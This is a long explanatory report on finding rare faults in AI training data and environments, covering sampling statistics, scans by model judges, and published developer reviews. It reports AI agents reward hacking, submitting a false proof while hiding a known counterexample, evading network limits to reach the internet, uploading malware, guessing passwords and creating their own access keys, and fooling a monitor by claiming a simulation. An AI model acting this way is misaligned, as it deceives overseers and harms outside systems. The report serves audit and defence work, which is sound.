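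Checking every cluster equally can even do worse than sampling episodes at random. Suppose one large cluster holds 50,000 street scenes and 2,500 of them share a fault. A single check in that cluster would find the fault 5% of the time, while 500 random episodes would include a case 71% of the time, because random sampling draws more episodes from large clusters. Spreading the checks in proportion to cluster size avoids this problem. On average, it does at least as well as random sampling, and better whenever the fault is more common in some clusters than in others. But 500 proportional checks come to one per 2,000 episodes, so the cluster of 300 dropped boxes would usually get none. Guaranteeing that cluster a check would take about 3,300 checks in total, or 167 hours.

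A designer with 50 hours could reasonably spend half of them checking one episode in every cluster, to cover the small, peculiar ones. The other half could go to checking 500 more episodes at random, to cover faults within large clusters.

### Estimating how common a hazard is

Once reviewers have found a hazard, the designer needs to know how common it is. The share of spot-checks that show the hazard is a wrong estimate if reviewers checked some clusters more than their size warranted. For example, a reviewer who sees one dropped box in 500 checks might estimate a prevalence of 0.2%. That is almost seven times too high, because reviewers checked the warehouse cluster as often as clusters many times its size.

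Statisticians correct for this by weighting each cluster by its size:

estimated prevalence = Σ Wₕ × pₕ

Here Wₕ is cluster h's share of all episodes, pₕ is the share of its watched episodes that contain the hazard, and Σ sums over all clusters. The warehouse cluster holds 0.03% of the episodes, and its one watched episode contains a dropped box, so the estimate is 0.03%, which is correct. For the door fault, the estimate is right only on average. Most spot-checks would include no door episode and give an estimate of zero. A spot-check that included a single case, in a cluster of average size, would give 0.2%, four times the true figure.

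The variance measures how much the estimate would jump around if the designer repeated the whole spot-check:

variance = Σ Wₕ² × Sₕ² ÷ nₕ

In this formula, nₕ is the number of episodes watched in cluster h, and Sₕ measures how much the cluster's episodes differ from one another. The formula omits a small correction that matters only when reviewers watch a large part of a cluster. For a hazard that is either present or absent, Sₕ² = Pₕ × (1 − Pₕ), where Pₕ is the true share of the cluster's episodes that contain it. To estimate Sₕ from the sample, reviewers have to watch at least two episodes per cluster, because variation can't be measured from one episode.

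The designer can also use the formula to divide the checks among clusters. One more check in cluster h lowers the variance by about Wₕ² × Sₕ² ÷ nₕ². The estimate is most precise when this reduction is the same in every cluster, because otherwise moving a check from one cluster to another would improve it. The reductions are equal when nₕ is proportional to Wₕ × Sₕ, so larger clusters and clusters with more varied episodes get more checks. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

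Suppose the 20,000 misplaced rewards all fall in 50 of the 500 clusters, each of average size, where they affect 20% of episodes. With 500 random checks, the estimate of 2% has a standard error, or typical miss, of 0.63 percentage points. One check per cluster reduces this only to 0.57. Neyman allocation assigns ten checks to each of the 50 affected clusters and none to the others, reducing the standard error to 0.18. If the misplaced rewards were spread evenly over all 500 clusters, one check per cluster would be no more precise than random sampling.

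That example also shows why Neyman allocation is a bad way to look for new hazards. It assigns no checks to 450 clusters because they contribute nothing to the uncertainty about one known fault, but any of them could contain a different one. It even assigns no checks to the warehouse cluster, where every episode contains a dropped box, because Pₕ is 1 and Sₕ is therefore 0.

A designer trying to find a hazard wants to minimize the chance of missing every case. A check in cluster h multiplies that chance by 1 − Pₕ, so a check helps most in the cluster where the hazard is most common, however small that cluster is. A single check in the warehouse cluster reduces the chance to zero. Since the designer doesn't know where a new hazard is common, it makes sense to check every cluster at least once, with extra checks where something seems strange. After finding a hazard, the designer can reallocate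 the checks to estimate its prevalence.

Neyman allocation also depends on the spread within each cluster, which nobody knows before watching. Recent research on evaluating AI systems has tried several ways around this. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a smaller model answer every test question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed, and used its consistency to estimate the spread in each group. With 70 graded answers, this reduced the squared error of a larger model's estimated score by up to 28% compared with random sampling. The method checks every group at least once. It also adds a constant to the estimated spread, so that the share of questions checked in one group is at most about 1.7 times the share in any other, apart from rounding. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead learns the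 spread during sampling and adjusts where it samples next.

A simpler design may be nearly as good. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied collections of AI answers that had both human judgments and scores from an automatic judge. They sorted the answers into ten groups by score, sampled each group in proportion to its size and averaged the human judgments using the weights above. Correcting this average with the scores reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main comparisons. Sampling groups out of proportion to their size helped more in some collections, but it increased the error when the judge was confident about answers on which human judgments varied.

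That failure could easily occur in generated worlds. A judge that gives full marks for dropped boxes may do so with complete confidence, so reviewers sent mostly to episodes where the judge is unsure would rarely see the warehouse. All three papers estimate an average, such as the share of correct answers, and the two that report detailed experiments used answers that people had already judged or that had a known key. Their results support proportional sampling for estimating something common, such as how often the judge and a human disagree, but they don't show that it finds rare hazards.

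### Checking what the review set aside

A designer who reads the map and opens only the suspicious clusters leaves most episodes unwatched. Lawyers face the same problem when a court case requires them to hand over every relevant document in a collection too large to read. Software predicts which documents are relevant, people read those most likely to be relevant, and the rest go into a discard pile. The lawyers then check a random sample of the pile, which is called an elusion test. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a help page from a maker of legal review software, defines the elusion rate as the share of the pile that is relevant, or the "error rate of the discard pile".

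From the elusion rate, lawyers can estimate recall, the share of the relevant documents that their review found:

recall = found ÷ (found + elusion rate × size of the pile)

*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives a worked example. Reviewers have found about 4,000 relevant documents and discarded 100,000. They read 1,078 of the discarded documents and find 3 relevant ones. They can then be 95% confident that the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is between 0.06% and 0.81%. At those rates, the discarded documents would include 60 to 810 relevant ones, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that the reviewers found, would be between 83% and 99%.

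The same test works on episodes, but the result is much less reassuring when hazards are rare. Suppose a designer opens suspicious clusters containing 50,000 episodes, finds all 300 dropped boxes in them, and sets aside the other 950,000 episodes. Reviewers then watch 500 random episodes from those set aside and see nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the episodes set aside, or 5,700, could still be faulty. The review's recall could therefore be as low as 300 ÷ 6,000, or 5%. To be confident that no more than 300 faulty episodes remain, and that recall is at least 50%, reviewers would have to watch 9,500 episodes without seeing a fault, which takes 475 hours. They would need to watch even more to allow for faults they miss.

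ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discard pile can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that people have already judged. Otherwise the test can't detect a relevant document that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected. A designer can make the same mistake by opening a strange cluster and wrongly deciding it is harmless. Relativity offers both kinds of test, and its guide *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends the one that samples everything. For a map, this means drawing some of the test episodes from clusters the designer has already opened and cleared, and giving them to someone who doesn't know the earlier verdict.

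Designers should also fix the sample size before they start. If 0.6% of the episodes are faulty, a random sample of 500 will contain no faulty ones about 5% of the time. A developer who draws up to five such samples, stopping at the first clean one, has about a 22% chance of getting a clean sample. Legal reviewers have had similar trouble deciding when to stop reading. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) note that most stopping rules for one common kind of software-assisted review lacked valid statistical guarantees, and they derived rules that have them. They also found that reading on past the target recall was a major source of unnecessary cost.

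The elusion test carries over least well in what it counts, because reviewers of generated worlds count only the faults they recognize. Lawyers, by contrast, can define relevance before they begin, and a trained reader can usually apply the definition to a single page. In the example above, the pile would also contain about 19,000 episodes with misplaced rewards. Reviewers who watched the videos without the scores would pass all of them, and the test would still give a clean result.

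## Searching for a named hazard

A reviewer who knows that some rewards are attached to the wrong episodes will compare each episode's reward with its video. A program told to look for the same mismatch can check all million episodes, so people only have to watch the ones it flags. Unlike a sample, this search covers the whole collection, but it works only if the program can recognize the hazard.

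### From a name to a test

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for searching the logs of AI systems. In a version adapted to training worlds, a designer names the hazard, writes a test that a program can apply to one episode at a time, and corrects the test after trying it on a small batch. A scan that uses little compute then applies the test to the whole collection, a stronger model rechecks whatever the scan flags, and people judge what remains.

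The test needs careful wording, because "faulty doors" could mean doors that stick, doors that vanish or doors that let the agent through. A usable test would check whether the agent gets from one side of a door to the other while the door stays shut. Even that wording leaves it unclear how to classify a bead curtain, or a swing door that closes behind the agent. Dubois and colleagues recommend giving the model examples of what counts and what doesn't, and requiring it to cite the relevant part of the log, because models sometimes report things that are clearly not there. For a video, the model could give the second at which the agent passes through the door.

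The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used similar methods to search its old test logs for AI agents that had cheated. CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewer models, since people could discard false alarms later but might never see a case the models had missed. The reviewer models were much more reliable when given the intended solution to each task. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by exploiting a particular vulnerability, but CAISI found that the model had instead flooded the server with random data. The automatic grader counted this as a success because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

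### What each kind of scan needs beforehand

The scan that takes the least computing is a text rule, which searches for exact words, numbers or codes. It works well when the hazard leaves an exact trace. If the log stores an episode number with every reward, for example, a few lines of code could find all 20,000 misplaced rewards. Text rules do worse with anything that people or models can phrase in many ways. Dubois and colleagues looked for agents that had refused their tasks by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few this way, but when they read further they found others that used none of these words. A text rule for the door fault could search only the written descriptions, so it would miss every episode whose description leaves the fault out.

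Similarity search needs at least one confirmed case, and the designer then opens the episodes whose vectors are closest to it. As with clustering, this works only if the vectors reflect the fault, which they probably don't for the door. *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* (2026) found a related problem in gameplay video. Showing a model reports of earlier bugs from similar-looking frames made the model flag bugs less accurately, because frames that looked alike often had unrelated bugs.

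A trained classifier learns from labeled examples to separate hazardous episodes from sound ones. It may need little enough compute to run on every episode, but it usually needs many examples of both kinds, and a designer who has just discovered the door fault has only one example of it. Dubois and colleagues suggest using artificial examples when real ones are rare. A designer could make some by playing in the generated worlds and backing into doors, although the classifier might then learn to recognize how the designer plays rather than the fault.

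A model judge needs only written instructions to start searching for a newly named hazard, which makes it the obvious choice, but it costs more per episode than the other scans. Like a describing model, it must be given the world's rules. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), it also needs a record of what happened earlier in the game.

The judge must also see enough of the video. In *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model was given clips that typically lasted about 9 seconds, and in 89% of cases it picked a frame that showed the bug. The paper recommends this method mainly for faults with strong visual cues, such as broken lighting or textures, and suggests that movement faults may require several frames or the whole video. The door fault is a movement fault. A single frame looks normal whether the agent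 is in front of the closed door or behind it.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a model judge finds 90% of the 500 door episodes and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,500. It flags 450 real cases and 9,995 sound episodes, 10,445 in all. Its precision, the share of flagged episodes that are in fact hazardous, is

450 ÷ 10,445 ≈ 4.3%

At 3 minutes each, people would need about 522 hours to check them. The precision is low because sound episodes outnumber faulty ones by 1,999 to 1, so even a small error rate on the sound ones produces a large pile. If a share q of episodes has the hazard, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

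precision = r × q ÷ (r × q + f × (1 − q))

For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate f would have to fall to about r × q = 0.045%, or one false alarm in roughly 2,200 sound episodes.

However, a designer may not need to check every flagged episode. The door fault is about 86 times as common among the flagged episodes as in the whole collection, so a random sample of 68 flagged episodes has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Watching them takes less than 3.5 hours, while a random sample of the whole collection with the same chance would take 300 hours. If the judge also outputs the time when the agent passes through the door, and a person needs only 20 seconds to check that moment, checking every flagged episode takes 58 hours.

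A designer who only wants to remove the fault could discard all 10,445 episodes without looking at them, since they make up about 1% of the collection and the world model can generate more. But the agent might then get less practice with doors, since most of the discarded episodes would involve them. Discarding the episodes would also leave in place the 50 missed cases and any worlds with faulty doors that the agent never backed into.

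These figures assume a good judge. If the judge found only a quarter of the door episodes, as Gemini 3.0 Pro did with glitches in third-person clips, and wrongly flagged 7% of fault-free episodes, it would flag about 70,000 episodes. Only 125 of these would be real door episodes, and people would need 3,500 hours to check all the flagged ones. A model told which fault to look for should do better than one looking for any glitch, but the designer has to measure this on known cases.

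Recall is harder to measure than precision because it depends on what the scan missed as well as what it flagged. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI can't yet confidently measure how often its system for monitoring AI agents misses problems in open-ended real use.

### Adding a second scan

A second model can reduce the number of flagged cases before people review them. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps 405 of the 450 real cases and only about 100 of the 9,995 false alarms. The last row of the table assumes instead that both models make the same mistake on a fifth of the false alarms, perhaps because these show open glass doors that look shut.

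| Search | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision | Hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% | 522 |
| Two scans, independent errors | 405 | 100 | 80% | 25 |
| Two scans, a fifth of false alarms shared | 405 | 2,079 | 16% | 124 |

The second scan loses 45 real cases, but people may still find more, because they miss fewer cases when most of the pile is real. For example, they would find 360 real cases if they missed 20% of those in the first pile, and 377 if they missed 7% of those in the second.

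A second scan run only on episodes the first one flagged can't recover anything the first one missed. A designer who cares most about recall could run both models on every episode and keep whatever either of them flags. If their errors are independent, this finds 495 of the 500 cases but also produces about 19,900 false alarms. If both models miss the same 50 cases, recall stays at 90% despite the extra false alarms.

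In practice, models do seem to share mistakes. *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* tested a second model on 19,738 frames from 41 hours of gameplay. When one model worked alone, an average of 50% of its flags in each video were right. The second model reviewed each of the first model's verdicts. Of the three reviewers tested, two lowered the share of correct flags to 47% or 48%, and the third raised it to 55%. Adding reports of earlier bugs with similar descriptions brought it to 57%. These gains were small and required double the time and cost. The same models' flags would be right much less often in the invented run, because the door fault is far rarer there than bugs were in those frames.

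The second model also saw the first one's verdict and reasoning, which may have led it to repeat the first one's mistakes. It seems safer to give the second model only the original recording. Choosing a model from another developer might also help, since Dubois and colleagues warn that model judges sometimes favor the output of models similar to themselves. CAISI had three models score each log and averaged their confidence. Their disagreements helped show where the instructions were unclear.

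### Anthropic's search for models that had reached the internet

In the largest published staged search, Anthropic looked for AI agents that had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake left some of the tests connected to the internet.

Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review began on July 23, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents. The two affected organizations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

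This first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic later explained that, to work quickly, it had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look as it goes. In August, while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic came across the missed transcripts and found a fourth incident among them, dating from January, before the other three. The 90% recall in the door example applies only to episodes that the scan examines, so a developer who leaves out part of the collection can miss far more than 10% of the relevant episodes.

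Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. At 3 minutes each, people would have needed 460,000 hours to check these, so Claude reviewed them instead. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

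The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small number. A search with 47% recall would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain, since earlier searches had already found them. The result makes it unlikely that many similar incidents remain, but it can't rule out a few.

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, a Claude model followed by a second filter, would probably have missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site where programmers get packages. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. Because of these statements, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning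 and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

Hiding the reasoning isn't always better, though. In another incident, the monitor flagged nothing in the model's actions and caught the harm only because the model mentioned it in its reasoning. A developer might do best to scan each record twice, with and without the agent's reasoning, and keep what either scan flags. The reward can also mislead a judge, so it makes sense to scan with and without that too.

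All of these were transcripts of language-model agents, which made the first stage much easier. An IP address has a fixed format, so a simple program can search for one in hundreds of millions of texts. The door fault has no such format, so even the first scan needs a model that can follow what happens in a video. Some hazards in generated worlds leave exact traces in the logs, as misplaced rewards might, and searching for those on Anthropic's scale looks feasible.

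### Illegal images in LAION-5B

A search can also be worthwhile when the data has been in use for years. LAION-5B is a public dataset of links to billions of images, and developers had used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the Stanford Internet Observatory's search of the dataset for child sexual abuse material.

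The audit began with links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Thiel then used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that, in one part of the dataset, a similarity search starting from 27 fingerprint matches returned 2,773 further results. The audit reported more than 3,000 suspected instances, and outside child-protection specialists confirmed 1,008.

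This shows that a targeted search can find a few thousand items among billions, which neither spot-checks nor a map could be expected to do. Thiel's search didn't find all of them. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes that Thiel examined only a subset of the files. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that LAION removed 2,236 links when it released a cleaned version the following year, more than twice the number the audit had confirmed.

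The hazard was already known before the audit. LAION's developers had tried to filter out such images, but Fortune (2023) reports that they might have done better if they had consulted child-safety experts earlier. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April 2023, eight months before the audit appeared. So naming a hazard achieves little unless someone also has a good test for it and runs it.

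Only part of the method carries over to generated worlds. Fingerprints work because people copy the same illegal images from site to site, and child-protection organizations keep lists of them. A world model produces new frames every time, so a list of known faulty episodes would not match them. Searching for episodes similar to a confirmed case could still help if the vectors capture the fault.

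### Hazards that nobody has named

The main objection to targeted search is that it finds only what someone thought to look for. Anthropic had the transcripts of its January incident for months and could have run the search that eventually found it at any time, but didn't because nobody was looking for models that had reached the internet by mistake. A developer who searches a million episodes for ten hazards and finds none has learned nothing about other hazards.

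One reply is that other methods can supply the names. Dubois and colleagues tell researchers to explore their logs before writing any test, partly by reading samples. Their own search for refusals began when they read low-scoring attempts to find out why a model had done so badly. A map can also supply names. If the summary of the warehouse cluster mentions dropped boxes, the designer can search the other 999,700 episodes for any object that the agent dropped and still got full reward for delivering.

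Searching for a named hazard works much better for some hazards than for others. The door fault has about a 1 in 7 chance of appearing in the summaries. Watching one episode from every cluster gives about a 16% chance of noticing it, if reviewers miss 30% of the cases they see. A designer who read the summaries and watched the episodes would spend about 33 hours and have only about a 28% chance of learning that the fault might exist. Once the designer knew to look for it, confirming it with a search would take an afternoon.

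Designers can also write tests that don't depend on naming the fault. CAISI asked its reviewer models to flag any successful solution that differed from the intended one, and gave them an "other" category for kinds of cheating that weren't on the list. A designer could likewise ask a judge to flag every episode in which the agent earned full reward without doing the task in the obvious way. This could catch the dropped boxes even if nobody had thought of them. It could also catch the door fault, but only where going through the door helped the agent. In a generated world, though, the obvious way to do a task may be unclear, and a broad test would produce more false alarms than a narrow one.

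Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a search that starts from people's reactions. OpenAI had models look for conversations in which a ChatGPT user's mood got worse, then work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. Other models then grouped the problems into themes, and the results matched known differences between versions of ChatGPT, although nobody had told the models what to expect. But this method relies on users who get annoyed when something goes wrong, and generated worlds have no such users. The nearest substitute may be to compare the reward with the verdict of a judge that sees only the video, though that comparison wouldn't reveal a door that has no effect on the score.

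If a hazard is missing from the collection, a search for it should find nothing. If a model flags 10,000 dim warehouses as night scenes, and the designer opens 300 of them at random and sees no night scene, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the flagged episodes, or 100, contain one. As long as the model rarely misses a real night scene, that limit is about 0.01% of the whole collection. Opening 300 random episodes from the whole collection would take the same 15 hours but could only show that the share was below 1%. A list of hazards from earlier training runs and other developers may help a designer think of searching for night scenes more than anything in the collection would.

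## What developers found when they reviewed training environments

Anthropic has published several accounts of reviewing its own training environments, covering models from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Most are in system cards, the documents a developer releases with a new model to describe its training and tests. The environments consist of text and computer desktops, not generated video, and Anthropic chose what to publish about its own work. But the faults were real, and the accounts often show whether reviewers had to look at a group of episodes, a single transcript (the written record of one episode), or the environment and its code to find them.

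### A false theorem in the training of Claude Opus 4

An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, often cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing code that returned the values a test expected. Anthropic noticed this only late in the model's training.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a review of a sample of the model's behavior at several stages of training. The reviewers used Clio, the map-making system described earlier, and Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce that uses language models to summarize and search transcripts of AI agents.

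The review uncovered reward hacking. It also uncovered tasks that Anthropic had made impossible by accident. In one of these, Opus 4 had to prove that for all real numbers x, y and z

6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²)))

If all three numbers are −1, the left side is 18 and the right side is −3 × (−3 + 3) = 0, so the statement is false. Opus 4 found this counterexample in its reasoning and wrote that it should tell the user. It then submitted something that looked like a proof and didn't mention the counterexample.

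A map could easily hide this fault. "The model wrote a proof of an inequality" describes the episode fairly and would place it among hundreds of sound ones. Someone has to compare the reasoning with the answer, or ask the describing model to do so, to notice the problem. Anthropic doesn't report which tool found which problem, how large the sample was, or whether anyone learned of a problem from a cluster summary. The review included a map and found real faults, but it's unclear how much the map contributed.

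In response to cheating by Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic improved the classifiers that detected cheating and trained a group of reviewers to recognize reward hacks in coding environments. It also rewrote instructions that didn't match what the reward measured, and made the reward harder to exploit. In one training environment, a classifier flagged 54% of attempts by Sonnet 3.7 and 15% of those by Opus 4.

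A second comparison suggests some caution about such figures. On coding tasks chosen because they tempt models to cheat, the rate of cheating detected by the classifier fell from 44% to 9%, a drop of about four fifths. Anthropic also ran the models' code through hidden tests, which a program that merely memorizes the visible tests will fail. By that measure, the rate fell from 23% to 13%, a drop of less than half. The two measures count somewhat different things. Still, a developer who repairs environments using a classifier should keep a separate check, because the repairs may remove only the cheating that the classifier recognizes.

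### A summary for every transcript

For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them recursively, condensing long material in stages, then scored each summary for how surprising or concerning the behavior was. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

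The main finding was that the model sometimes got around network restrictions, reached the internet and downloaded data that let it skip part of its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of all training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In about 0.2% of episodes, the summarizing tool flagged a broader pattern in which the model gained extra access when something blocked it. For example, the model opened a command line from a desktop meant to prevent this, or recovered information deliberately hidden from it. Instructions to avoid such actions didn't always work. The researchers also saw stranger behavior in a few episodes, such as the model retrying a failed action hundreds of times.

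The attempts to reach the internet were exactly as rare as the door fault in the invented run, and that fault has only about a 1 in 7 chance of appearing in the cluster summaries. Anthropic could find the attempts because it summarized each transcript separately.

Suppose the sample contained 300,000 transcripts, and 150 of them included an attempt to reach the internet. If the summaries of half of those 150 transcripts mentioned the attempt, half of the summaries that mentioned it received a high score, and researchers read one high-scoring summary in ten, they would have a 98% chance of reading about at least one attempt. Suppose instead that Anthropic had sorted the same transcripts into 150 clusters of 2,000 and summarized each cluster from 50 of its transcripts. The summaries would draw on 7,500 transcripts, about four of which would contain an attempt. If the summarizing model mentioned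 a one-off oddity 1 time in 20, it would leave out all four attempts more than 80% of the time.

The map would work better if the attempts fell mostly in a few kinds of task, as they might if only some tasks gave the model a reason to go online. Anthropic doesn't break the attempts down by task. The review is strong evidence that summaries of single episodes can reveal rare hazards, but little evidence about summaries of clusters. It also doesn't show how many attempts the summaries omitted, since nobody appears to have checked them against the full transcripts.

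A developer of generated worlds could copy the method with modest extra work. A model already has to describe every episode to make a map, so it could also score each description. But since most generated clips contain something physically odd, the score would have to count only odd events that helped the agent earn its reward.

### Notes to a reviewer who wasn't there

In February 2026, during the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in their instructions, but the model had begun writing these notes in environments that didn't. It had also learned to load its answers with disclaimers and caveats, which earned it a reward meant to encourage honesty.

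The company went back to a copy of the model saved before it had learned these habits, discarding three days of training. It changed the environments and then resumed.

The evidence for both habits is that they recur across transcripts, especially on tasks where they make no sense. Neither looks alarming in a single transcript, because a note to a reviewer is ordinary politeness if a reviewer exists, and one cautious answer may be justified. A map could show such a pattern well if the model writing the descriptions had been asked how the agent writes as well as what it was working on. Anthropic doesn't say whether it spotted the pattern with a summary, a classifier or a person reading transcripts.

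The same remedy would work for an agent in generated worlds if the developer also removed any stored attempts that had taught it the bad habit. SIMA 2 learns from a bank of stored attempts, so restoring an earlier agent wouldn't be enough if the bank still held the ones that had taught the habit.

### When reviewers can't keep up

By spring 2026, Anthropic had an automated system that reviewed every environment before and during training, but the company was making environments faster than the system could vet them. A person had to rule on each environment the system flagged, and faults began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them.

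A simple model shows why such a system breaks down quite suddenly. If a new environments arrive each week, the system flags a share f of them, and people can settle s flags a week, then after t weeks

backlog = (f × a − s) × t

as long as f × a is larger than s. Suppose 1,000 environments arrive each week, the system flags 10%, and people settle 60. The backlog grows by 40 a week and reaches 480 after 12 weeks. At 500 environments a week, the same staff would have had no backlog at all.

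In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software underneath them and required every environment and reward to follow an agreed specification. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it during the freeze, and a repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings. One would guess a far smaller share from the transcripts of Mythos Preview, in which the model reached the internet in only 1 episode in 10,000. The two figures count different faults, but part of the gap is expected. An environment can be open to cheating for months before an agent tries the right trick, and until then its transcripts look sound.

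Some faulty environments stayed in training because human reviewers wrongly dismissed the automated system's flags as false alarms. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects environment owners to help make the flags more accurate. Anthropic doesn't explain why reviewers made these mistakes. A backlog would encourage reviewers to decide quickly, and they might also come to expect false alarms if most flags were false. The experiments on rare targets found a similar shift toward answering "no".

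These dismissals matter for maps because a program had already pointed to a specific environment, which seemed to be the difficult part, and the person assigned to check it still made the wrong decision. A designer who reads that agents in one cluster "sometimes release the box early" gets a much weaker warning, along with 499 other summaries.

### Reasoning that leaked into the reward

A language model usually writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, since that could teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. In 2026 the company found that it had accidentally rewarded or punished the reasoning, and traced the mistake to several incorrect settings in the software that ran its training environments.

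Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the program that computed the reward could see the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Opus 4.6 also had a separate, much smaller leak near the end of its training. A comment on the post quotes an explanation that the 8% leak was confined to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments.

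This occurred at a rate of 8%, 160 times the rate of attempts to reach the internet, and was concentrated in three kinds of task. Neither the summaries nor the transcripts could have revealed it, because a transcript records what the model wrote but not which parts of it the reward program read. To find it, reviewers had to look at the reward program's input.

Redwood Research argues that this would have been easy. If someone had examined the exact input to the reward in 100 randomly chosen episodes, the chance of including at least one leak would have been

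1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

Even 36 episodes would have given a 95% chance. The post adds that the person must know the reasoning isn't supposed to be there. It estimates that noticing the fault would have taken a few hours, and that one person could have set up a fairly reliable check on every environment in a couple of weeks. The post calls these estimates speculative because its author didn't know how Anthropic's teams were organized.

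The smaller leak would have been much harder to catch. It affected less than 0.01% of episodes, so finding it with 95% confidence would have taken at least about 30,000 random samples. Redwood Research suggests aiming some checks at especially influential parts of training, such as the end. If the leak had affected 0.01% of all episodes, all in the last 1% of training, it would have affected 1% of the episodes there, and about 300 random samples from that part would have been enough.

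The post also proposes a test that requires no reading. A program takes a random episode, changes only the reasoning, and computes the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning is affecting the reward. The program can repeat this on very many episodes, so it could also find leaks too rare for a person to come across.

Both checks suit generated worlds because the judge and the log are ordinary software, even when the world isn't. In the invented run, 2% of the rewards belong to another episode. A reviewer could take 150 random episodes and check whether the video the judge scored came from the episode that received the score. This would have about a 95% chance of exposing the error, and it would catch mismatches that a viewer can't see because the wrong reward happens to fit the video. A designer could also give the judge two versions of an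 episode that differ only in something irrelevant, such as wall color, and check that the scores agree.

It is less clear how much harm the leaks did. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but mainly for reasons other than the leaks. It also praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, and notes that those models often state openly that they intend to misbehave. Regardless, the leaks left Anthropic with less reason to trust the written reasoning that reviewers and monitors rely on.

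### Login screens without passwords

The freeze didn't catch every fault. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one in environments where a model operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In a small fraction of the training tasks, the model faced a login screen and had no password. The way to earn the reward was to guess, for example by entering "admin" and "admin123". In more extreme cases, the model created new access keys for itself to get past the screen.

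Reviewers found this by hand, relatively early in the training run. They then built a test from computer environments that hadn't shown the problem during training. Every Claude model they tested tried to guess or otherwise obtain a password in every attempt. Mythos 5.1 also tampered more seriously with the environment in around 20% of attempts.

Anthropic concludes that the habit had spread from the faulty tasks to others. That is plausible, but the test doesn't establish how much of the habit came from the faulty tasks, because it didn't include a model that had never trained on such tasks. That model might also try a few common passwords if it couldn't proceed without one.

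After the discovery, Anthropic audited every environment in the computer-use mix. Around half rewarded cheating or left an obvious way to cheat. Anthropic removed these from future training runs until it could improve them, and added new environments that discourage cheating.

The company had tested the environments for this kind of fault before using them. It says the tests missed faults because it had run them with older, less capable models that couldn't find some of the tricks, and because it hadn't retested older environments after improving its procedure.

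A short calculation shows how much the tester's ability matters. If a model finds a trick with probability h each time it tries, the chance that it finds it within k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − h)ᵏ

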